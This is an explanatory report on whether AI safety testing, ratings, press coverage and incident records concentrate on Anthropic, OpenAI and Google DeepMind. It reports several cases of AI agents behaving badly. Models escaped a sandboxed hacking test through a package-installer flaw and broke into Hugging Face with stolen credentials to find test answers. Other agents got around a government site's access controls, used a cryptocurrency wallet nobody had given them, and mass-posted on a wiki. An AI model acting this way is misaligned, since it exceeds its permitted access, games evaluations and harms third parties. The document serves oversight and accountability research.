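# Is AI safety scrutiny concentrated on the largest developers?

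## What does safety scrutiny consist of, and which developers count as small?

AI safety scrutiny means finding out what an AI model can do, how it misbehaves, and whether its developer's safeguards work in practice. Developers do much of this work themselves. Outside testers, rating projects, governments and journalists do the rest, but their time is limited, so they have to choose which developers to examine. The worry is that they keep choosing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose public models are the most capable in late 2026, while hardly anyone examines models from other developers that reach very large numbers of people.

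At least three outside groups tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released publicly on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, got access on 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, where earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, recounts how Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) contributed findings on the model's misbehaviour, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in a section of his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.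 UK AISI also ran a hacking test and published the results two weeks after release.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download, in 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compared what developers reported about safeguards for the most-downloaded open models of 2025. For Qwen3, it found one to three sentences on the curation of training data. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. Alibaba may well have tested more than it published, but outsiders can't tell. Qwen3 is also much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, so some of the tests above would matter less for it. However, Qwen models are widely used. The model-sharing site Hugging Face counted 2,045 million downloads of all Qwen versions in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's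 most downloaded open model*, and Alibaba itself claims more than 3 billion.

### The forms of scrutiny

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Developers report their tests, along with the model's risks and safeguards, in a system card or model card, a document released with the model. An open-weight model has trained parameters (the numbers that make it work) that anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's own service.

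The developer's own staff have the deepest access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model before GPT-6.2, covers jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards), mental-health conversations, deception of users, and how easily a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. One test simulated more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal coding work, which outsiders could not have done because they don't have the data. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also admitted there that the new model had become harder to monitor, so these documents do include unfavourable findings, but the developer decides what to test and what to publish. Much of this remains voluntary. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies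 that published or updated a framework for managing severe risks in 2025.

Some developers invite outsiders to test their models before release, but a developer that invites no one gets none of this scrutiny. The evaluation group METR (2026) listed what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version with safeguards removed, the model's raw reasoning text, a set-up guide, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three jobs for such testers: checking the developer's own evaluations, applying different methods (including red-teaming), and supplying expertise or extra staff. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of the work to the developer, and concedes that few organisations can do it well. Brundage,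 Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object that the terms usually sit in private contracts, and that developers can influence what testers examine and what they publish.

Once a model is public, anyone can test it with an account, or with a download and a computer big enough to run it. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessment is of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI to see how useful they were, and a safety tester can work the same way. However, this kind of testing can miss problems that a model's safeguards hide. GPT-6.2 Astra with its full public safeguards refused all of SecureBio's screening-evasion requests, because the filters caught them. A tester with an ordinary account would most likely have seen only refusals, and not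 known that the model without those filters had stopped refusing.

Open weights remove that obstacle, since testers, like anyone else, can switch off the filters, retrain the model and inspect its insides. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer cannot withdraw an open model after a tester finds a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the older version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded.

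Rating a company takes even less access, often just public documents. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company item by item, giving one point for adequate disclosure and zero otherwise. Alibaba gets three points on the first sixteen items, which all concern training data. The graders had little information about this data. For example, the Qwen3 technical report lists "safety" after educational value, fields and domains among the labels that Alibaba attached to more than 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but doesn't explain it. A low score is evidence that a company disclosed little. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, and a company could earn a high score by describing a dangerous model thoroughly.

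Government testing can go further than any of these when the developer cooperates. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which only the developer can arrange for a closed model. But cooperation has limits. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). UK AISI did take part in testing the earlier GPT-5.5 but could not properly test the final safeguards, which, in the view of Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), left the public relying on OpenAI's word about them. Laws now require some developers to evaluate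 their models, depending on where they operate and how large the model is. Governments can test open-weight models without negotiating access, though they still have to decide that a model is worth testing.

Reporters can cover a model without having access to it, but they often rely on tests that someone else has run. The day after UK AISI published its hacking results, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported to a general audience that the model had broken into the network in all 12 runs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) argues that selective media coverage strengthens some signals and weakens others before they reach customers, funders and regulators. According to the paper, regulators can't observe a model's capabilities directly and act partly on what they read. A developer whose models no one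 tests therefore tends to get little news coverage unless something goes badly wrong.

Incident records list cases where something went wrong, but only those that someone observed and was willing to report. A short record can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that nobody was watching it. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test begun on 25 July. OpenAI disclosed 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involving another lab's models. These events are publicly known because a government team was watching and a company chose to disclose them. Neither condition holds when a modified open-weight model misbehaves on a private computer.

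### Small by which measure?

People who say small developers escape scrutiny could mean small in revenue, staff, training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model), capability or number of users. These measures rank developers very differently. Microsoft and Amazon have far more revenue and staff than Anthropic or OpenAI, but less capable models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese startups, earn far less than Meta but have very widely used models. DeepSeek was among the most-downloaded recent model families of 2025, along with Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025).

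Ranking developers by capability gives yet another order. Brundage and colleagues call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the strongest open-weight models trail by six to twelve months, so a startup with modest revenue can be a frontier developer. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a number, but it has become a less reliable guide to capability because, as Bengio and colleagues note, more of the recent improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

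Use may be the hardest to measure. Closed services count users, while open-weight developers count downloads, and one company's servers can download the same file many times. Even so, the gaps in downloads are large enough to be meaningful. Fortune (2026) reported in August, from Hugging Face's figures, that Google had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta 227 million, compared with roughly 2 billion for Qwen. Widely used models aren't necessarily powerful. Praas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, drew more than 750 million downloads in 2025.

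Since no single measure will do, it helps to sort developers by the kind of company they are and the way they release models:

- The leading three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- Other large companies include Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Money is no obstacle to outside testing here, whatever the standing of their models.
- The best-known open-weight developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. Outsiders can test their open models without asking.
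- Everyone else covers regional labs, makers of image and video models, companies that sell AI companions, and people who modify models that others have made.

The groups overlap, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also publish open weights. Alibaba has very large revenue and belongs with the open-weight developers only because of how it releases Qwen. "Smaller developer" will therefore mean any developer outside the first two groups except Alibaba.

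The remaining developers probably shouldn't be dismissed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, individual users, rather than companies or labs, made the models behind 13.9% of the 2025 downloads in that study's data. Most of those models are presumably harmless. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have retrained thousands of text models to remove their safeguards. Documentation from these developers is thin. In a sample of 100 Hugging Face model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that safety evaluation came up often but rarely in any depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found essentially no relation between how popular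 an open-weight model was and how fully its maker documented it. What the cards disclosed about safety depended mainly on who the developer was.

### A comparison from finance, and three separate questions

Finance has a well-studied version of the same pattern. Stock analysts research listed companies and publish forecasts for investors, and the number who regularly follow a company is its analyst coverage. Large companies have many analysts, while small ones often have one or none. Economists can estimate the value of coverage from cases where a company lost analysts for reasons unrelated to the company. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an analyst who takes up a neglected company starts from accounts it must publish by law, whereas an AI tester may start from a model card with two sentences on safety.

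People tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether scrutiny is concentrated, which can be answered by counting, although counting tests per company, per download or per unit of risk could give quite different results. The second is whether the concentration does harm, which depends on what happens at the developers nobody examines. Flaws might stay in place, for example, or a company might skip safety work because no one will check. The third is whether the concentration is a mistake, which is harder to settle because good testers are scarce and time spent on Qwen can't be spent on GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio caught the missing refusals less than three weeks before one of the world's most capable models went public. If the same people had spent that time on a Mistral model, they might have found something worse, or nothing, and OpenAI might have released its model without the fix.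 Neglect of smaller developers could do real damage even if focusing on the largest ones is the best use of testers' time.

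## How unevenly are evaluations and safety disclosures spread across developers?

Nobody keeps a register of all safety tests, so comparisons of scrutiny across developers rely on partial counts. Several research groups have produced such counts since 2025, some by tallying tests and others by grading companies on what they publish. All of them found large differences between developers, but some of the biggest companies did badly, and each group left out many developers.

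### Counting tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, identifies who ran each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models. Developers ran 68% of them themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card, and the same outside organisations recur across developers. Some of these organisations receive money from developers whose models they help to test. The outside evaluations could also be unevenly spread across models. If a few heavily tested models account for most of them, many of the other cards cite no outside evaluations.

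Brundage and colleagues, relying partly on their own experience, describe the same small field, in which only a few developers take part. Their examples are four private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government bodies, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

The system-card data, including the 68% figure, cover only developers that publish system cards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results. Releases like this aren't counted, and outsiders probably do an even smaller share of the testing at developers that don't publish system cards. On the other hand, system cards can't include tests that academics run after release.

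In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also looked for tests published after a model's release. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They divided social impact into seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report on each topic from 0 to 3: 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the test worked.

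Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party studies scored 2.64. Some of this gap comes from how the data were collected and scored. A developer's report scores zero on every topic it skips, and half of the 186 reports skipped even sensitive content, the best-covered topic. A third-party study is included only because it tested something, so it can hardly score zero. Still, a customer who read only the developers' reports would learn very little about most of these topics.

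The outside studies in this dataset differ from the work of SecureBio and UK AISI. Reuel and colleagues reviewed reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they deal with other dangers, such as biological weapons. A developer could therefore have many entries in the dataset even if no one has checked whether its models help with an attack.

American models drew the most third-party evaluations and Chinese models the second most. Reuel and colleagues think testers mainly choose popular models, although reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to find. Their counts for 25 developers, alphabetically from Ai2 to Lightricks, give a partial measure of concentration. These developers have 992 third-party evaluations in total. Google has 242, Alibaba 216 and Anthropic 184, together 65% of the total. BigScience, a volunteer research project, has 76, DeepSeek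 66, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, 52. Amazon has only 13. Thirteen of the 25 developers have three or fewer.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It equals 1 if one developer gets all the tests, and 0.04 if 25 developers get the same number each. Here it comes to:

0.244² + 0.218² + 0.185² + (22 smaller squares) ≈ 0.159

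The tests are about as concentrated as if six developers shared them equally and the other 19 got none (1 / 0.159 ≈ 6.3).

This partial index lists 25 developers alphabetically and stops at Lightricks, so it leaves out Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The paper's totals by topic add up to 2,719 third-party evaluations, so nearly two thirds went to developers outside the 25, probably many of them to OpenAI and Meta. Google, Alibaba and Anthropic have 24% of the full total, so the true top three have at least that share. The dataset also lists different sizes and variants of a model separately, and Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, so a single leaderboard might add several entries to Alibaba's count.

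Still, outsiders also test models from developers other than the leading three. Alibaba received more outside evaluations than Anthropic, probably in part because of its open weights. For example, Alibaba had 18 outside evaluations of environmental impact and Anthropic had none, presumably because outsiders can measure a model's electricity use only if they run it themselves.

Alibaba may still be under-tested relative to how much its models are used. Its Qwen models had about five times the downloads of Google's open models in 2026, but the two companies had similar numbers of outside evaluations. The comparison is rough because Reuel and colleagues finished their search in October 2025 and Google's evaluation count presumably includes its closed Gemini models.

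Both measures of concentration leave out developers that nobody has tested. A developer with no tests has a share of zero, so adding a thousand of them would change neither the 65% nor the 0.159. Finding them would require listing developers first and then searching for tests of each one. Reuel and colleagues did roughly this, but they built their list from leaderboards, existing ratings and similar sources, which favour well-known models. They accept that this could explain part of the pattern, but still conclude that testers leave whole categories of models under-examined.

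### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. To choose them, the Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, started from an 11 April ranking of models on the comparison site Arena. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the ranking's top ten, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research. The index does not grade Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or Moonshot.

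Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in up to six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The evidence came from public sources and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87) got a D-. xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

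The leading three developers get the highest grades from the Future of Life Institute, but those grades partly reward openness to outside scrutiny. Three of the six indicators for risk assessment cover outside reviews, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in risk assessment. In another area, companies get credit for answering the Institute's own survey, which all of the leading three did and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The Institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

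The "current harms" area depends less on disclosure, because much of the evidence comes from public safety benchmarks that outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- there, fairly close to the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta (D-) and xAI (F). The area also covers privacy, past incidents and military contracts, so it isn't a clean test of how safe the models are, but the grades suggest that the leading three's advantage over these two Chinese developers comes partly from disclosure and access. The same explanation doesn't work for Mistral, which also got an F in this area. The Institute told it to improve its weak benchmark results.

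*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only disclosure. Its 100 items range from training data to whistleblower protection. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to report on themselves, down from 14 the year before. The researchers then compiled reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining ten got no score. Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) never replied. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer.

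The researchers left out Microsoft and Nvidia when they declined to take part, but scored Anthropic and xAI despite their refusal because of their position at the technical frontier. Scrutiny here depended on a company's importance in AI rather than its size.

Developers averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. IBM scored 95, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78. All three sell mainly to businesses, and Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google. The middle group, made up of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

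Some of the differences in scores reflect effort as much as openness. Companies could respond to a draft of their scores, and their responses raised the average by nearly ten points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. For the six companies that submitted nothing, Wan and colleagues searched public documents and had an AI agent search separately. On average, the agent found material on 13 items per company that the human team had missed. The researchers added this material to the reports, but it shows how easily an outsider can overlook information that a company has published.

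Many of the index's 100 items also have little to do with safety. Anthropic and OpenAI lost most of the points for disclosing how they built their models, including the data and energy they used. On the five items about risks, they each got 60%, the same as AI21 Labs and behind only IBM. Google, Meta and DeepSeek got 20%, while Alibaba, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI got 0%. Someone who cares mainly about dangerous capabilities would rank these companies rather differently than the overall index does.

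Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will manage catastrophic risks, for instance by naming the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. The 65 criteria were drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework, so that result is somewhat suspect. Google DeepMind got 20%, slightly less than Meta. A company that copied the best passage on every point from its rivals would score 54%.

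Stelling and colleagues excluded system cards and research papers because companies differ a lot in how much they publish, and counting everything could have favoured the larger ones. The results depend on this choice. AI Lab Watch, an earlier project that considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Only companies that had published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul could get a rating. Six others, including Mistral, MiniMax and Z.ai, had promised a framework at the summit but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. The ratings therefore omit most of the best-known open-weight developers, which makes the industry look better than it is. The median of the 12 scores is 18%. Because the ratings measure published commitments, a company without a framework arguably deserves a zero, and adding zeros for these eight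 companies would lower the median to 10.5%. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

The Institute's experts also used SaferAI's indicators when they graded frameworks, so the fact that both projects put Anthropic and OpenAI first is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be.

### Size is a poor guide

The table below compares the results. The safety grades come from the Future of Life Institute, the framework ratings from Stelling and colleagues, and the transparency results from Wan and colleagues. The last column shows the average score, out of 3, that Reuel and colleagues gave each developer's own reports on social impact. A dash means the company has no published result in that column.

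| Developer | Safety grade | Framework rating | Transparency | Own social-impact reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | middle group | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | middle group | 0.74 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | C | 20% | middle group | 1.30 |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | middle group | 1.18 |
| Microsoft | – | 18% | declined | 0.70 |
| Amazon | – | 18% | middle group (39) | 0.57 |
| Nvidia | – | 16% | declined | 0.07 |
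| xAI | F | 16% | bottom group (14) | 0 |
| IBM | – | – | top group (95) | 0.71 |
| Alibaba | D- | no framework | middle group | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | F | no framework | middle group | 0.77 |
| Z.ai | D- | no framework | no reply | 0.29 |
| Mistral | F | no framework | bottom group | 0.32 |
| Moonshot | – | – | – | 0.25 |
| Cohere | – | 8% | declined | 1.00 |
| G42 | – | 24% | – | 0.86 |

Larger companies do not always do better. Nvidia reported almost nothing about social impact, and Tencent, a large Chinese company that isn't in the table, scored zero. xAI did badly in every column. It had the money for safety work, and its draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version dropped them. DeepSeek reported on social impact in slightly more detail than OpenAI, although it failed the Institute's grading.

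Cohere is fairly open about bias but promises very little about catastrophic risk, while Anthropic is nearly the reverse. Cohere averaged 1.0 on social impact, about twice Anthropic's 0.51. Much of the difference comes from unequal performance across groups, where Cohere scored 2.0 and Anthropic 0.67. But Cohere's safety framework got the lowest rating of all 12, at 8%. Cohere had explicitly excluded nuclear risks and the possibility of AI systems copying themselves because it considered research on these dangers immature.

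Wan and colleagues suggest that companies largely choose how open to be. On most of the larger subjects in their index, some companies disclosed nearly everything while others disclosed nothing, so it is possible for a developer to publish this information. Reuel and colleagues report that Meta described bias in detail for its early Llama models, then cut back to vague mentions for its most recent release. An employee of a commercial developer told them that evaluations often happen only when they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

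How much a developer discloses is also separate from how much outsiders examine it. IBM is the most open company in the transparency index by a wide margin, yet neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI rated it. By contrast, the data that Reuel and colleagues collected include 184 outside evaluations of Anthropic's models, but the company disclosed at most three of the 34 transparency items about how it built its flagship model. One person interviewed for the social-impact study said that OpenAI and Anthropic test very intensively for sensitive content, but their published reports on it averaged only 1.29 and 1.33 out of 3.

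Openness and evaluation don't make a model safe, because a developer can publish or receive bad results and release the model anyway. The highest grades also mean little in absolute terms. The best company in the Institute's index got a C+, and the Institute found that the top three companies and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

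Customers and regulators can at least tell from a low grade that someone has assessed the developer. Moonshot has only one score in the table, for its own reporting, and the four projects behind the table don't include any specialist makers of AI companions. These companies' models could be better or worse than xAI's, but nobody could tell which from these ratings.

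## Do the press and incident records follow the same few companies?

Reporters and the people who run incident databases don't need a developer's permission, so they could cover some of the companies that testers and rating projects miss. They cover a somewhat different set of companies. OpenAI gets far more news coverage than Anthropic, DeepSeek gets more than Google's Gemini, and Tesla and Facebook appear often in the incident records. However, the AI system's developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents in one large database, and some of those developers could easily be small.

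### Who gets the news coverage

Carma, a firm that sells media monitoring, has produced one of the few counts of coverage by company. Its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarises 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. OpenAI got 22% of the coverage of companies and Anthropic got 4%. Among models, ChatGPT featured in 36% of coverage, DeepSeek in 19%, Gemini in 11% and Anthropic's Claude in 4%.

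The press doesn't simply follow the leading three. DeepSeek is tiny compared with Google, but it got more coverage than Gemini and Claude combined. Carma links some of the attention to government bans and geopolitical worries in February 2025, which suggests that reporters can start covering a small company very quickly if it is newsworthy. The amount of coverage doesn't show that they looked closely at how DeepSeek's models behave.

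These figures measure fame better than they measure scrutiny. An article about a funding round counts as much as an investigation into what a chatbot tells teenagers, and Carma rated 57% of the coverage as positive. There doesn't seem to be a published count of safety reporting by developer. Safety reporting is probably concentrated too, since the tests that reporters draw on mostly concern well-known developers, but the ranking of developers could look quite different from Carma's.

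### What the incident databases contain

Three sources that track AI incidents all depend on published stories. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and experts, mostly based on news reports. A second database, AIAAIC, is also curated by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically groups news articles about AI incidents.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three sources and removed duplicates and events without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. They used language models to identify the companies that had provided or deployed each system. To compare incidents with companies' financial filings, they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies registered with the US securities regulator. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Tesla,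 Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of these.

That 76% leaves out every private company, and three quarters of all incidents involve no registered company. The five companies' matched incidents make up about 16% of all 9,001. But OpenAI, which is private, has more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X come next among companies outside the sample. Alphabet and OpenAI, two of the leading three, therefore have the longest records among the companies the researchers could identify.

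Many of the entries do not involve chatbots or image generators. Tesla's are mostly crashes involving driver assistance. Older counts of the AI Incident Database show how much the ranking depends on the year and on what counts as AI. In 2024 the privacy company Surfshark counted 48 incidents for Facebook, 40 for Tesla, 39 for OpenAI, 33 for Google and 24 for Amazon, together more than 35% of the database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted only the companies that deployed the systems, and put Tesla (39) ahead of Facebook (36), with about 6% each. In the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which reclassifies the same database, OpenAI leads with 14% and Meta follows with 10%, by a measure limited to the ten most-reported developers. OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

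The tracker also lists the developer as unknown in almost half of the incidents, which can hide the role of smaller developers. According to the MIT Risk Repository, systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and the victim of a cloned voice usually can't tell which company's software made it. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise found no named company that provided or deployed the system in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. Some of these unidentified systems presumably come from large companies, but others will be small commercial products or modified open-weight models, and a ranking of named developers leaves out all of them.

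The databases' reliance on news creates other gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. This omission is serious for companion apps, where dependence is one of the main worries.

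Aviation documents its accidents much better than the AI industry documents its incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how specialist teams investigate air accidents at length and publish detailed records. The AI Incident Database was supposed to grow into a network in which companies and governments shared information, but after eight years the people who run it acknowledge that this hasn't happened as hoped. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched.

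### Why a company that discloses more can look worse

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents depends on how often people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If one developer's models misbehave 100 times and it publishes 20 of the cases, while another's misbehave 300 times and it publishes three, the first developer will have nearly seven times as many incidents on record despite having a third as many in total.

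Their own case study shows how much a few disclosures can matter. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nine of the twelve entries were individual cases or safety tests, so most of the increase presumably comes from the other three, which each combine many cases. One of those three is based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users, so the company's record looks worse than it would if it had never counted such cases.

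Incident monitors can include safety research. *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes researchers finding a problem and working out how to correct it. The OECD classifies OpenAI's own warning as a hazard in another entry, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). Allmendinger and colleagues screened out entries like these, but a search of the monitor for "OpenAI" would return them alongside real accidents.

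OpenAI's published cases of agent misbehaviour are the clearest example. Its disclosure page listed 19 by 16 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). (The 19 events from UK AISI's cyber test are a separate count.) In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and paid for something with it. Most developers have no comparable list, so we can infer very little from the count about whether OpenAI's agents are worse than anyone else's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out more generally that company disclosures partly reflect how much a company invests in detection.

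Some of the 19 cases are alarming on any reading, and OpenAI did not disclose everything voluntarily, so its openness does not necessarily account for its problems.

### Would a smaller developer have noticed the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software used to install packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

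Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but did not name a developer. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as responsible. This shows that a small company can detect an attack and disclose it quickly. But Hugging Face was the victim, which gave it a strong reason to look. It is less clear whether a small developer would notice that its own model was the attacker.

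OpenAI struggled with this despite its resources. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In October, OpenAI added four cases from June to its list, three of which it had not known about until August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. A developer with a handful of safety staff and no such monitoring would probably have missed most of these events. If its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the incident databases might well have listed the developer as unknown.

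A small developer might have fewer incidents to detect. The model mainly responsible for this one was an internal research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and weaker models are less likely to find new flaws and chain them together. Many small developers may also not run tests like ExploitGym, which makes this kind of accident rarer but means they know less about what their models can do.

It is harder to say whether they would publish, because OpenAI's disclosures came partly under pressure. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then admitted that it hadn't disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's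 *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Eleven days after the admission, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and the first six reports.

Press attention seems to have led other companies to disclose incidents too. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Reporters already call both companies every day. A developer that nobody calls has less reason to disclose an incident, particularly after seeing Alabama's attorney general subpoena OpenAI. The law does little to change this. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws so far wouldn't cover these events.

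Outside investigation has limits even at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, for an analysis of the breach covering only 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and June fell outside that period.

### When attention did reach smaller companies

Reporters and regulators have sometimes examined much less prominent products, occasionally early on. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority, which was not responding to a death, cited press reports and its own tests showing that the app gave children unsuitable replies and didn't check their age. Snap, which is far smaller than Meta, added safeguards to its My AI chatbot in April 2023, after a *Washington Post* columnist posed as a teenager and got advice on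 hiding the smell of alcohol.

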